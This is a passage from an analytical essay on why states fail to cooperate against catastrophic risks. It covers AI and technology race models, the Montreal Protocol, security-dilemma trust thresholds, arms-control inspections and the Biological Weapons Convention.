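Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works. If the system fails, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A working system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus "enmity" to the others, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

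Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities, including its own, cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger is therefore greatest if both are weak, because then even the winner has taken large risks.

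When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from a close race. At an enmity of 1, the weaker team gives up all safety, and the leader can keep a safety level only as high as its lead. A lead of 0.2 therefore means an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more lets the leader be completely safe. When the maximum capability is high, close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so public knowledge is the most dangerous. The last row shows an exception that Armstrong and colleagues also found. When enmity and the maximum capability are both low, it is safer for teams to know both capabilities than to know only their own.

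These results depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption by adding luck. In its model, the "decisiveness" of the race determines how much a better performance raises a state's chance of winning. If decisiveness is low, cutting corners adds little to that chance, so states act safely. Under most conditions, the danger rises as decisiveness increases.

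Luck also changes the effect of information. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their main illustration, with an enmity of 0.9, the threshold is a decisiveness of 6, where a small lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Public knowledge is safer below that threshold because a leader whose lead is no longer decisive quickly becomes more careful, and its rival follows. Ignorance of all capabilities, including one's own, remains at least as safe as private knowledge, but a government can hardly choose not to know what its own laboratories can do.

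They also considered races in which the loser runs dangerous tests too. Each state then bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution, but part of the benefit depends on what its rival does, so both take less care and the risk rises.

The historical evidence for the model is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one case for each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap. Their example of a public race between close rivals is the American response to the satellite Sputnik. Their example of a state that lacked reliable information about its rival and believed itself far behind is the American missile build-up. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, but by 1961 the Soviet Union had 4 and the United States had 40. Both episodes involve the same two rivals and stem from events of October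 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and Khrushchev boasted about missile production, so it is hard to tell whether the American government was responding to public or private information.

A bigger disaster need not make racers more careful either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a loss shared by everyone cancels out when each side decides whether to move first, much as the shared loss in the two-state payoff table gave a state no reason to hold back if its rival raced. Barrett's conclusion that a large enough loss deters free riding rests on a different assumption, that each country can change the odds of catastrophe by its own effort. In a pre-emption race, a state may only be able to change who causes the catastrophe.

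*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms developing a technology while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster begins once the leading firm's capability exceeds what that research can make safe. In one pattern of play the paper studies, the firm behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance above the safe level and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. When the firms are level, both pause unless they are too far above the safe level, in which case both race. Under some conditions, permanent racing is the only equilibrium. Restraint is easier to sustain early because risk rises with distance above the safe level but never at an increasing rate, so a firm already far above it adds less risk by going further.

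### From models to governments

Students playing for about €20 are a weak guide to how a cabinet would act. They were anonymous, equal in wealth and power, and played the real game only once. Governments negotiate for years and can punish each other through trade or withdraw from an agreement. The exact success rates are therefore of little use outside the laboratory. The difference between the treatments is more likely to carry over, because it appeared where the incentives changed and because players' aversion to risk had no visible effect on their behaviour in the 2012 experiment.

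The experiments may also have been too favourable to cooperation, because players knew the exact range of the threshold and that every value in it was equally likely. Governments facing a new technology have no agreed range, and may not agree that a threshold exists. Uncertainty persists even after decades of climate research. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, attribute the Paris Agreement's two temperature limits (well below 2°C, and ideally 1.5°C) to deep uncertainty about where the danger begins. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* criticises the whole approach, arguing that such thresholds are too uncertain and abstract to prompt action or to serve as policy goals. Barrett and Dannenberg's results partly support this view. They suggest that a threshold can work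 as a goal, but only if scientists can locate it very precisely, which they are least likely to manage for a new technology.

The result depends little on the smooth cost curves. The experiments used two fixed prices instead and found the pattern that the theory predicts. The result also depends little on whether effort comes in small units or large blocks, such as cancelling a whole weapons test. In the example with the range of 50 to 250, a block of 25 units costs 25 and is worth 18.75 to the country that gives it, the same ratio as for a single unit. The prisoner's dilemma returns because uncertainty makes the expected benefit of effort rise gradually, so no single contribution seems to make the difference between safety and catastrophe.

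A more doubtful assumption is that states' efforts add up. One country's emission cuts can make up for another's neglect, but nine careful laboratories do not cancel out the risk from a tenth that releases a pathogen. The race models are more realistic for such dangers because the outcome depends on the safety of whoever deploys the technology. Their weakness is that states choose a safety level once and cannot respond to what they later learn about a rival. Inspections and secrecy change what rivals learn, so the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues is a reason to ask how decisive a race is before assuming that more openness will make it less dangerous.

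The number of countries also matters. Suppose the ten countries' combined loss of 1,500 fell on just two, 750 each, with the threshold still anywhere from 50 to 250. An extra unit of effort would be worth 3.75 to the country that made it, and giving 125 each would be stable. Dangerous technologies that only a few states can build may therefore be easier to restrain than carbon emissions, but only if those states bear most of the loss or care about the people who do. If each of the two counted a loss of only 150, a unit would again be worth 0.75, and neither would give anything.

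## Why states that see a danger still decline to act

A state that counts only a fifth of the losses from a catastrophe, like the two states in the last example, has little reason to pay to prevent it. Governments undercount these losses partly because leaders leave office before the benefits of prevention arrive, and partly because most of the victims would be foreigners or people not yet born. Even a government that counts the whole loss may leave the work to others, give in to pressure from a domestic industry, or refuse a deal that helps a rival more than itself.

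### Short terms and distant victims

Suppose a danger has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost one country 1,000 and everyone else, including future generations, another 9,000. The country's government could end the danger for good by paying 60 once. This would spare the country an expected loss of 5 a year, so it would recover the cost in about 12 years. But a leader with four years left in office would see only 20 of that benefit before leaving, and so declines to pay. Each successor faces the same calculation and declines too.

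In this example, a government would act if it had either more patience or more concern for outsiders. A government that looked 50 years ahead would expect to save about 220, even if it cared only about its own citizens. A leader with four years left who counted everybody's losses would expect to save about 200. Reformers would therefore need to correct only one of two faults, leaders' short-sightedness or their partiality to their own country.

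A yearly risk of 0.5% is plausible for nuclear war. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* uses a statistical model based on documented close calls to estimate that a civilisation with nuclear weapons on high alert faces a yearly risk of roughly 0.1% to 1%. At a constant rate, the chance of catastrophe is 0.4% to 4% over a four-year term of office, but 10% to 63% over a century. The model suggests that the risk fell after the Cold War, though the record is too short to show by how much.

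*Recursive expectations approach in policymaking*, a study of policy failures in Japan, points out that people usually treat nuclear deterrence as a game between two hostile powers, although a full-scale war would do unbearable harm to the rest of the world. It proposes a treaty under which many other countries would impose sanctions for pre-emptive nuclear use, so the attacker would bear some of the harm it did to outsiders. Sanctions would hardly stop a government that expected to be destroyed anyway, but they might affect a decision to use one small weapon first.

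### Free riders and lobbies

When many countries contribute to a danger, each can hope that the others will remove it, as in the ten-country example with an uncertain threshold. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound the United States without also requiring developing countries to limit their emissions in the same period. Both sides accepted that somebody ought to act, but developing countries argued that rich ones had caused most of the problem and should go first.

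A limit on a technology can also fail in domestic politics even if it would benefit the country overall. Suppose a ban would cost ten firms $100 million each and save 200 million people $10 each. The country would have a net gain of $1 billion. But each firm would lobby hard against the ban to keep its $100 million, while few people would write to a politician in support of it to save $10.

### Relative gains

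Relative gains are what a state gains from a deal compared with what its rival gains. Realists, who see international relations as a competition for survival, think states care about relative gains because a rival's strength may later become a threat. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* explains that if two states discuss cutting their nuclear arsenals, each will ask whether it is making the greater sacrifice.

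*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this concern as a formula. A state's security equals its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. The same formula can be applied to the gains from any bargain. With a coefficient of 0.5, a state accepts a deal that gives it 10 and its rival 18, because the rival's gain counts as a loss of only 9. It refuses if the rival would get 21. Both states will accept a deal only if neither gains more than twice as much as the other. At a coefficient of 0.9, neither can gain more than about 1.1 times as much, and at 1 no deal can make both better off.

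The paper concludes that competing states will reduce safety to the minimum. But its formula includes no loss from a disaster, because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and AI pursuing the wrong aims as a later one. If the formula included a disaster that hit both states equally, each state's own loss would be offset by its gain from the rival's loss. With a coefficient of 0.75 on the rival's loss, a state would count only a quarter of its own loss, and with a coefficient of 1 it would count none. Few governments would be indifferent to the destruction of their own country because an enemy would be destroyed too. Relative gains therefore better explain why states reject lopsided limits than why they would accept a common catastrophe.

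Scholars have long disagreed about how much states care about relative gains. Neoliberal institutionalists, who stress the benefits of international institutions, argue that states often cooperate for absolute gains, especially on trade, health and the environment. Negotiators can also even out a lopsided arms deal by linking it to trade. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 1991 that how much states care about relative gains depends on whether a rival could use its gains in war. This seems the best way to reconcile the two views. It implies that the technologies with the greatest military value will be the hardest to limit, however dangerous they are.

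### Threats to humanity and threats to the nation

Political scientists call it "securitisation" when leaders present something as a threat to survival and so justify measures outside ordinary politics. When the threat is to humanity as a whole, the term is "macrosecuritisation". The Canadian scholar Nathan Sears spent much of his career studying why macrosecuritisation so often fails. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy centred on the survival of humanity. In his later dissertation, whose abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he found that the outcome depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed or were rivals. The decision falls to them because there is no world government. When they are rivals, each tends to see the other as the more urgent danger, and to see a weapon that threatens everyone as essential to its own security.

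Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, similarly argues that the strategic culture of rival great powers gave deterrence an intellectual justification and obscured the case for protecting humanity. Lewis-Jones concludes that this case will succeed only if states express it in terms of their own national security.

Sears's theory has to explain a mixed record. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a Cambridge researcher, lists nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter among the threats on which the great powers agreed. The failures it lists include international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. Belfield doubts that the treaty against biological weapons was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The theory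 could also be circular if the main evidence of consensus is that states agreed to act. The United States and the Soviet Union were still bitter rivals when they backed the treaty against nuclear proliferation in 1968. That treaty mostly restrained other countries, which may explain the two powers' support better than any general consensus does.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) offer another explanation, which places less weight on rivalry. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, they study the atomic control talks of the 1940s and the climate debates of 1987 to 1992. They argue that policymakers in a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" threats to humanity, that is, to treat them as permanent.

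Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2026) builds on Sears's work. Rendall asks how states come to adopt a technology that could destroy them and then find it too hard to give up, which he calls lock-in. He finds two causes in the history of nuclear weapons.

The atomic bomb is a case of the Collingridge dilemma, because people disagreed about the threat until the bomb had become hard to give up. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, or even a world government. Truman was only partly persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea.

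The second cause would operate even if everyone had agreed from the start. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major war less frequent but far more destructive when it comes. Deterrence may be unlikely to fail soon, but it will fail eventually if states rely on it forever. Since most of the expected harm falls on later generations, deterrence may still be a good gamble for people alive today if they think only of themselves. Each later generation can reason the same way, until deterrence fails and war comes.

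Rendall expects the same pattern if governments spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. A war or pandemic might one day stop the spraying and send temperatures soaring, but the risk in any single year would seem small enough for governments to keep burning fossil fuels. AI fits the pattern less well if superintelligence is a danger humanity has to get through only once. Rendall replies that keeping AI safe may be an endless task, in which case small yearly risks would accumulate there too.

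His claim that nuclear weapons are a bad bargain across all generations depends on how many major wars they prevent, which nobody knows. If they prevent many, abolishing them would also harm future generations, and states at war might hurry to rebuild them. Lock-in has not prevented large cuts, either. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,300 in 2025 (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*). But governments have found it much easier to shrink arsenals than to give them up. Walker (2020), who prefers the term "embeddedness", wants analysts to describe this resistance to disarmament plainly, so that nuclear decision-makers cannot easily hide behind vague promises to disarm eventually.

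### Rare disasters and public attention

Voters could in principle force leaders to take a longer view. Rendall reports that many Americans and Russians, during the Cold War and more recently, have thought they had a sizeable chance of dying in a nuclear war. Yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986 the sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues suggested that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future, unlike unemployment and inflation, and felt they could do nothing to prevent it. Rendall connects this with the "tragedy of the uncommons", the neglect of threats that are rare but enormous. Few people now alive have experienced a nuclear attack, so the danger is not vivid.

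Americans foresaw the danger, and if anything their estimates seem high. *Americans perceive likelihood of nuclear weapons risk as 50/50 tossup* (2020) describes research by Kristyn Karl and Ashley Lytle in which Americans on average put the odds of a nuclear detonation on US soil at about even. That figure could include terrorism, and people often answer "50%" when they have no idea. A question with a time limit is more informative. Verasight's *Nuclear war within three years seems unlikely to half of Americans* reports that in an October 2024 survey of 1,000 adults, 32% thought nuclear war likely within three years and 50% thought it unlikely. Even 32% is a large share to expect nuclear war so soon, yet other issues dominated the election a month later.

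The survey evidence is patchy. Kause and colleagues searched for research since the Cold War on how people respond to nuclear weapons, and found 256 suitable articles among 18,505 search results. Much of it was one-off studies, so it is hard to tell how responses have changed over time.

### What policymakers say

Officials have more information than voters, and more power to act on it. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. The researchers found them through trusted contacts and recommendations. In interviews of 30 to 80 minutes between late 2019 and 2020, they asked open questions about the dangers of technology over the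 next 50 to 100 years and the obstacles to governing them. They then coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

Many interviewees were sceptical of existing arrangements, and several expected improvement only after a disaster. In late 2019, a senior government adviser predicted that the world would start taking pandemics seriously too late, as America had with terrorism after 11 September 2001.

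Many of their explanations match the mechanisms above. Public health agencies struggle to get steady funding, and finance ministries ask what return they will get on "preparedness". A UN health specialist said that a country producing something scarce in a crisis would serve its own citizens first, because its politicians would be "skewered" if they did not. The director of a non-governmental organisation worried that strict rules in one place might send businesses elsewhere.

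Interviewees also blamed inattention. One compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think past the next task. Another had persuaded a congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant sum to ethics research even though the member of Congress did not really care about the subject. Nathan and Hyams conclude that policymakers neglect some catastrophic risks almost by accident. This is encouraging, because a government that has never considered a risk should be easier to persuade than one that has considered it and declined to act. But Nathan and Hyams found no comparable opportunity in their interviews for dealing with economic and strategic competition.

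Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people and do not claim that this sample represents all policymakers. The governments and institutions they name are Western or international, so the study provides little evidence of how officials in Moscow or Beijing think. The interviewees were also mostly explaining why other people fail to act. Their accounts are good evidence about budget fights but less reliable evidence about what heads of government would sacrifice.

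### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Almost all the obstacles described so far were present. The harm would build up over decades and fall on every country, each government could leave the cuts to others, and a profitable industry opposed limits. Yet in September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase out these chemicals, and the protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations.

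The figures for the United States help to explain why. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. Making the same cuts alone would still have brought it about $1.4 trillion. Estimates over such a long period depend heavily on how much weight the analyst gives to future lives, but even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, the benefits of acting alone would have exceeded the cost. The American government needed to count less than 1% of the protocol's benefit to its own people to justify joining, whereas a state in the worked example of two racing states held back only if it counted more than half the loss.

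American CFC producers had fought limits for years, but in September 1986 their lobby group accepted international limits on the growth of production. DuPont, the largest producer, soon took a similar position. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and firms feared further national rules that would not bind their foreign competitors. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and it stood to profit from selling substitutes. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans wanted a treaty because of those potential profits. This suspicion was a commercial version of the worry about relative gains.

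Other governments needed more persuasion. Parties to the protocol had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and later some products that contained them. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more trade. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. China and India still did not join because they wanted cheap refrigeration for their growing populations. In 1990 richer countries created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching away from CFCs, with $160 million for its first three years and $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

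States may have acted on ozone simply because it was cheap to do so. The contrast with climate change supports this explanation. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated in 2000 that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. The United States never ratified the treaty. Scientific certainty does not explain the difference, because scientists had not yet established what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica when states signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, in September 1987.

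The objection is largely right about the American decision, but it leaves out how compliance became cheap. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new limits looked unlikely, and expanded it again once limits looked likely, so the prospect of regulation helped lower the cost of complying. For China and India, the fund and the trade rules directly changed the incentives. The more serious limitation is that CFCs gave no country a military advantage, so the protocol is weak evidence that similar inducements would persuade a state to give up a weapon.

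### Unwilling or unconvinced

DuPont's final change of position shows how hard it is to tell unwillingness from disbelief. In 1975 the company had promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were dangerous. In early March 1988 three senators asked it to keep that promise, and its chairman refused, saying the science did not justify large cuts. On 15 March a panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced it would stop production.

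DuPont's quick response to better evidence suggests that it had honestly doubted the danger, but a company that cared only about profit could have made the same announcement in the same week. The Senate had approved the protocol by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March, and DuPont now faced a shrinking market for CFCs and a growing one for substitutes.

It is harder to tell why a government declines to act, because an official who does not want to act can nearly always plead uncertainty about a new danger. One check is to ask in advance what finding would change the official's mind, a question DuPont roughly answered in its promise. An official who demands stronger evidence after each new finding is probably not just unsure. Accepting a forecast is also weak evidence that an official is willing to act. Nathan and Hyams point to climate policy, where senior officials have long accepted the science without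 acting decisively. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar pattern in AI, where every major player professes support for "responsible AI" while the race delays concrete limits.

*Splitting Atomic Minds*, a study of the psychoanalyst Hanna Segal, describes her idea of "disavowal", in which people know that nuclear war is possible and deny it at the same time. Psychoanalytic claims are difficult to test, but the idea fits people who expect a nuclear war but don't name it as a national problem. If reluctance to accept the burdens of acting can produce disbelief in this way, a government may need a less burdensome way to act before it will take a warning seriously.

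## Why willing states do not trust each other

Two governments that both see a danger and take into account the whole loss it could cause are in an assurance game. Neither wants to cheat a rival that keeps its word, yet both may end up racing.

A government willing to cooperate can still have three doubts about its rival. It may suspect that the rival secretly prefers winning to mutual restraint. It may believe the rival's present leaders but expect them, or their successors, to change course later. And it may fear that it would discover cheating too late to catch up. A rival can ease the first doubt by taking a risk that a hostile state would avoid. Taking such a risk does little to ease the third, because detecting cheating in time requires inspectors, satellites or spies.

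### The security dilemma

States struggle to judge a rival's aims because weapons bought for protection often look like weapons bought for attack. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer therefore make other states less safe, as Jervis (1978) described in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. The other states then arm in response. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, trace this idea to work by John Herz in 1950 and Herbert Butterfield in 1951.

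States have few ways to protect themselves that alarm only potential attackers, as bars on a window alarm only burglars. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off any rival's trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, objected that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German navy was aimed at Britain, but the British often overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies already were to the British navy.

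Officials can also fail to consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did, and recommended building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. An official who leaves out that outcome will recommend racing no matter how honest he thinks the rival is.

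### How much trust restraint requires

Let R be a state's payoff when both sides restrain themselves, T its payoff when it races alone, P when both race, and S when it alone holds back. Let p be the chance, in its own estimate, that the rival will show restraint. Restraint then gives it pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing gives it pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good when p(R − T) is at least (1 − p)(P − S), which means:

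p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

A state that holds back loses P − S if its rival races and gains R − T if its rival also holds back. In the payoff table for two racing states, a state that counts the whole loss has R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Both differences are therefore 1, so the threshold is one half.

Moderate doubts about a rival can together lead a government to race. A government might think it 80% likely that its rival has peaceful aims, and 60% likely that a peaceful rival would keep its promise. Either doubt alone would leave the chance of restraint above one half, but together they lower it to 48%, so a government that requires at least even odds would race.

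One frightened state is also enough to make both race. In the model Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse, a state that is fully confident of its rival's good intentions will still race if it knows the rival distrusts it, because it expects the rival to race out of fear and its best response is to race too. Voicing suspicion can therefore make it come true, as Jervis also observed.

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain, which could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not safely wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. American officials later disagreed in a similar way about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the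 United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic.

Early detection gives a state some of the same margin. If the state that held back discovers cheating soon enough to recover half of what it would have lost, S rises from 0 to 0.5, and the trust it needs falls from one half to one third. Detection may also make cheating less rewarding, because the rival would respond quickly. If the payoff from racing alone also fell to 2, the trust needed would fall to one fifth.

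### Promises that may not hold later

A commitment problem arises when a state sincerely makes a promise that it may not be in its interest to keep later. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, because values shift, new people come to power and new opportunities appear. In the worked example, a state does not want to race alone as long as the payoff from doing so is 3. If a breakthrough later raised that payoff to 5, the state would do better by breaking its promise. A rival that foresees this has a reason to race now, while the two are still level.

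In 1922 Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited its large warships. The treaty and its successor held back competition in such ships for more than a decade, but Japan abandoned the limits in the 1930s. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to political change in Japan. The Japanese delegates might have been sincere when they signed, but they could not have known what a government would want 12 years later.

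Negotiators cannot control what future leaders will want, but they can make breaking an agreement slower or less rewarding. Battleships took years to build, so a government that changed its mind could gain little before others responded. An agreement to destroy production equipment similarly delays any advantage from cheating. These delays help only if somebody notices the decision to cheat.

### Reassurance through risk

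A government with peaceful aims cannot convince others just by saying so, because a hostile government would say the same. It has to do something that a hostile government would have too much to lose by imitating. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that this can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a version of the model in which two players meet twice. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it alone defects, 0 if both defect and −1 if it alone cooperates. A hostile player has the same payoffs, except that it gets 2 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual cooperation. Neither player knows the other's type. The payoffs from the first meeting are multiplied by a number that represents that meeting's stakes.

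Suppose each player has a one in three chance of being benign. A hostile player that cooperates in the first meeting gives up an amount equal to the stakes, whatever the other player does. In return it has a one in three chance of winning a benign player's confidence and taking 2 from it in the second meeting, an expected gain of two thirds. If the stakes are higher than two thirds, the hostile player will not pretend to be benign.

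A benign player that cooperates in the first meeting gains the stakes if the other is benign and loses them if the other is hostile. With a one in three chance that the other is benign, it expects to lose a third of the stakes. But it also has a one in three chance of gaining 2 from mutual cooperation later, so it will cooperate if the stakes are at most 2. When the stakes are between two thirds and 2, only benign players cooperate, so they can recognise each other.

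Kydd's model implies that suitable stakes exist however little trust the two sides start with, but the range of suitable stakes shrinks as trust falls. If each player had a one in ten chance of being benign, the same arithmetic would give a range of 0.2 to 0.25. A government that slightly misjudged the stakes would then make a gesture that was either too safe to prove anything or too dangerous to be worth the risk.

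Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for money at Purdue University. Riskier gestures were indeed better evidence that a player was benign. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated first were benign, compared with almost 85% at the highest. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating at intermediate stakes, as the model predicts.

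But low initial trust remained an obstacle. When each player had a one in three chance of being benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second meeting 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Reassurance may well be harder between states, because governments don't know the exact payoffs and odds, as the students did. But governments can talk, and they can make many small gestures, while the students could make only one.

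It is also uncertain how often states that would both prefer peace drive each other into conflict. Kydd concluded in a 2005 book that such tragedies are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not hold when states deal with each other repeatedly. If one state mistakes a harmless act for a hostile one and retaliates, the other may not know about the mistake and will see an unprovoked attack. In their model, a single error can start a long or even permanent conflict, and this can remain likely even when errors are very rare. They cite then US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which most Americans considered consistent with existing policy and China considered a serious escalation.

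### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections can reduce the need for trust by catching cheating early, but they can also expose military secrets unrelated to cheating. Suppose this exposure cuts a state's payoff from mutual restraint from 4 to 3.2. The state's gain from restraint over cheating when its rival shows restraint, R − T, then shrinks from 1 to 0.2. Even with early detection, the state now needs to be about 71% sure that its rival will show restraint, so the inspections have made agreement harder.

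| Arrangement | Payoff if both restrain themselves | Payoff for restraint alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| Early detection, no secrets exposed | 4 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Early detection, secrets exposed | 3.2 | 0.5 | 71% |
| No useful detection, secrets exposed | 3.2 | 0 | 83% |
| Immediate detection and response, no secrets exposed | 4 | 1 | None |

Racing alone brings 3 and mutual racing brings 1 in every row. If exposure cut the payoff from mutual restraint below 3, the state would refuse even if it trusted its rival completely.

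Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main reason arms control is rare. In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches it. An agreement has to let the watching state detect cheating reliably enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the watching state would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces. If inspections did not affect the military balance, the two could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the first state could accept enough inspection to make detection certain.

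They support the theory with negotiations from three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship before long. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so limits on aircraft would have needed inspections. Allied supervision of Germany after 1918 had shown that inspections could work, but Britain did not want them at home. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and it feared that inspections would show France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

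Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Most disputes were about his palaces and the Special Security Office, which hid weapons work and also guarded him. He had reason to worry, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had something to hide.

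Coe and Vaynman overstate their case when they conclude that without the trade-off the United States could have satisfied itself about Iraq's weapons and the 2003 war would not have happened. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so American distrust was partly justified. Permanent inspections could have dealt with the risk of a restart, but they would not have made the United States content to leave Saddam in power.

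Their clearest case is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up land-based intermediate-range missiles. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later decided they could not accept such inspections themselves. In the second round, they asked for access to one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, came to believe that their armed forces were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

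The rivals and the missiles were the same in both rounds, so the new inspection rules probably mattered. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in between, and the Americans may also have changed their minds about Soviet aims. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important but does not show how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

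### The Biological Weapons Convention

The trade-off should be worst for weapons that a state can make quickly, in small places, with equipment that has civilian uses. Biological weapons fit this description better than almost any other weapons. Ward (2004) writes in *The BWC Protocol* that equipment in a single room could produce enough of a pathogen for a devastating attack, and that almost all of the equipment has legitimate uses.

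The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first arms control treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, but it had no inspection system. A party that suspected another of cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The main Western powers could accept such a weak treaty because they did not think they had much to lose. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In the formula, P − S was small, so the treaty required little trust.

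The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Sverdlovsk site had done offensive work, but Ward reports that Russian diplomats later went back to blaming the meat.

The simplest explanation for the Soviet biological weapons programme is that Soviet leaders wanted the weapons and did not expect to be caught. Distrust may have contributed. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed that the United States had renounced biological weapons. But if American cheating had been their only worry, Soviet leaders could have pressed for inspections. Instead, they resisted intrusive inspections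 until the mid-1980s.

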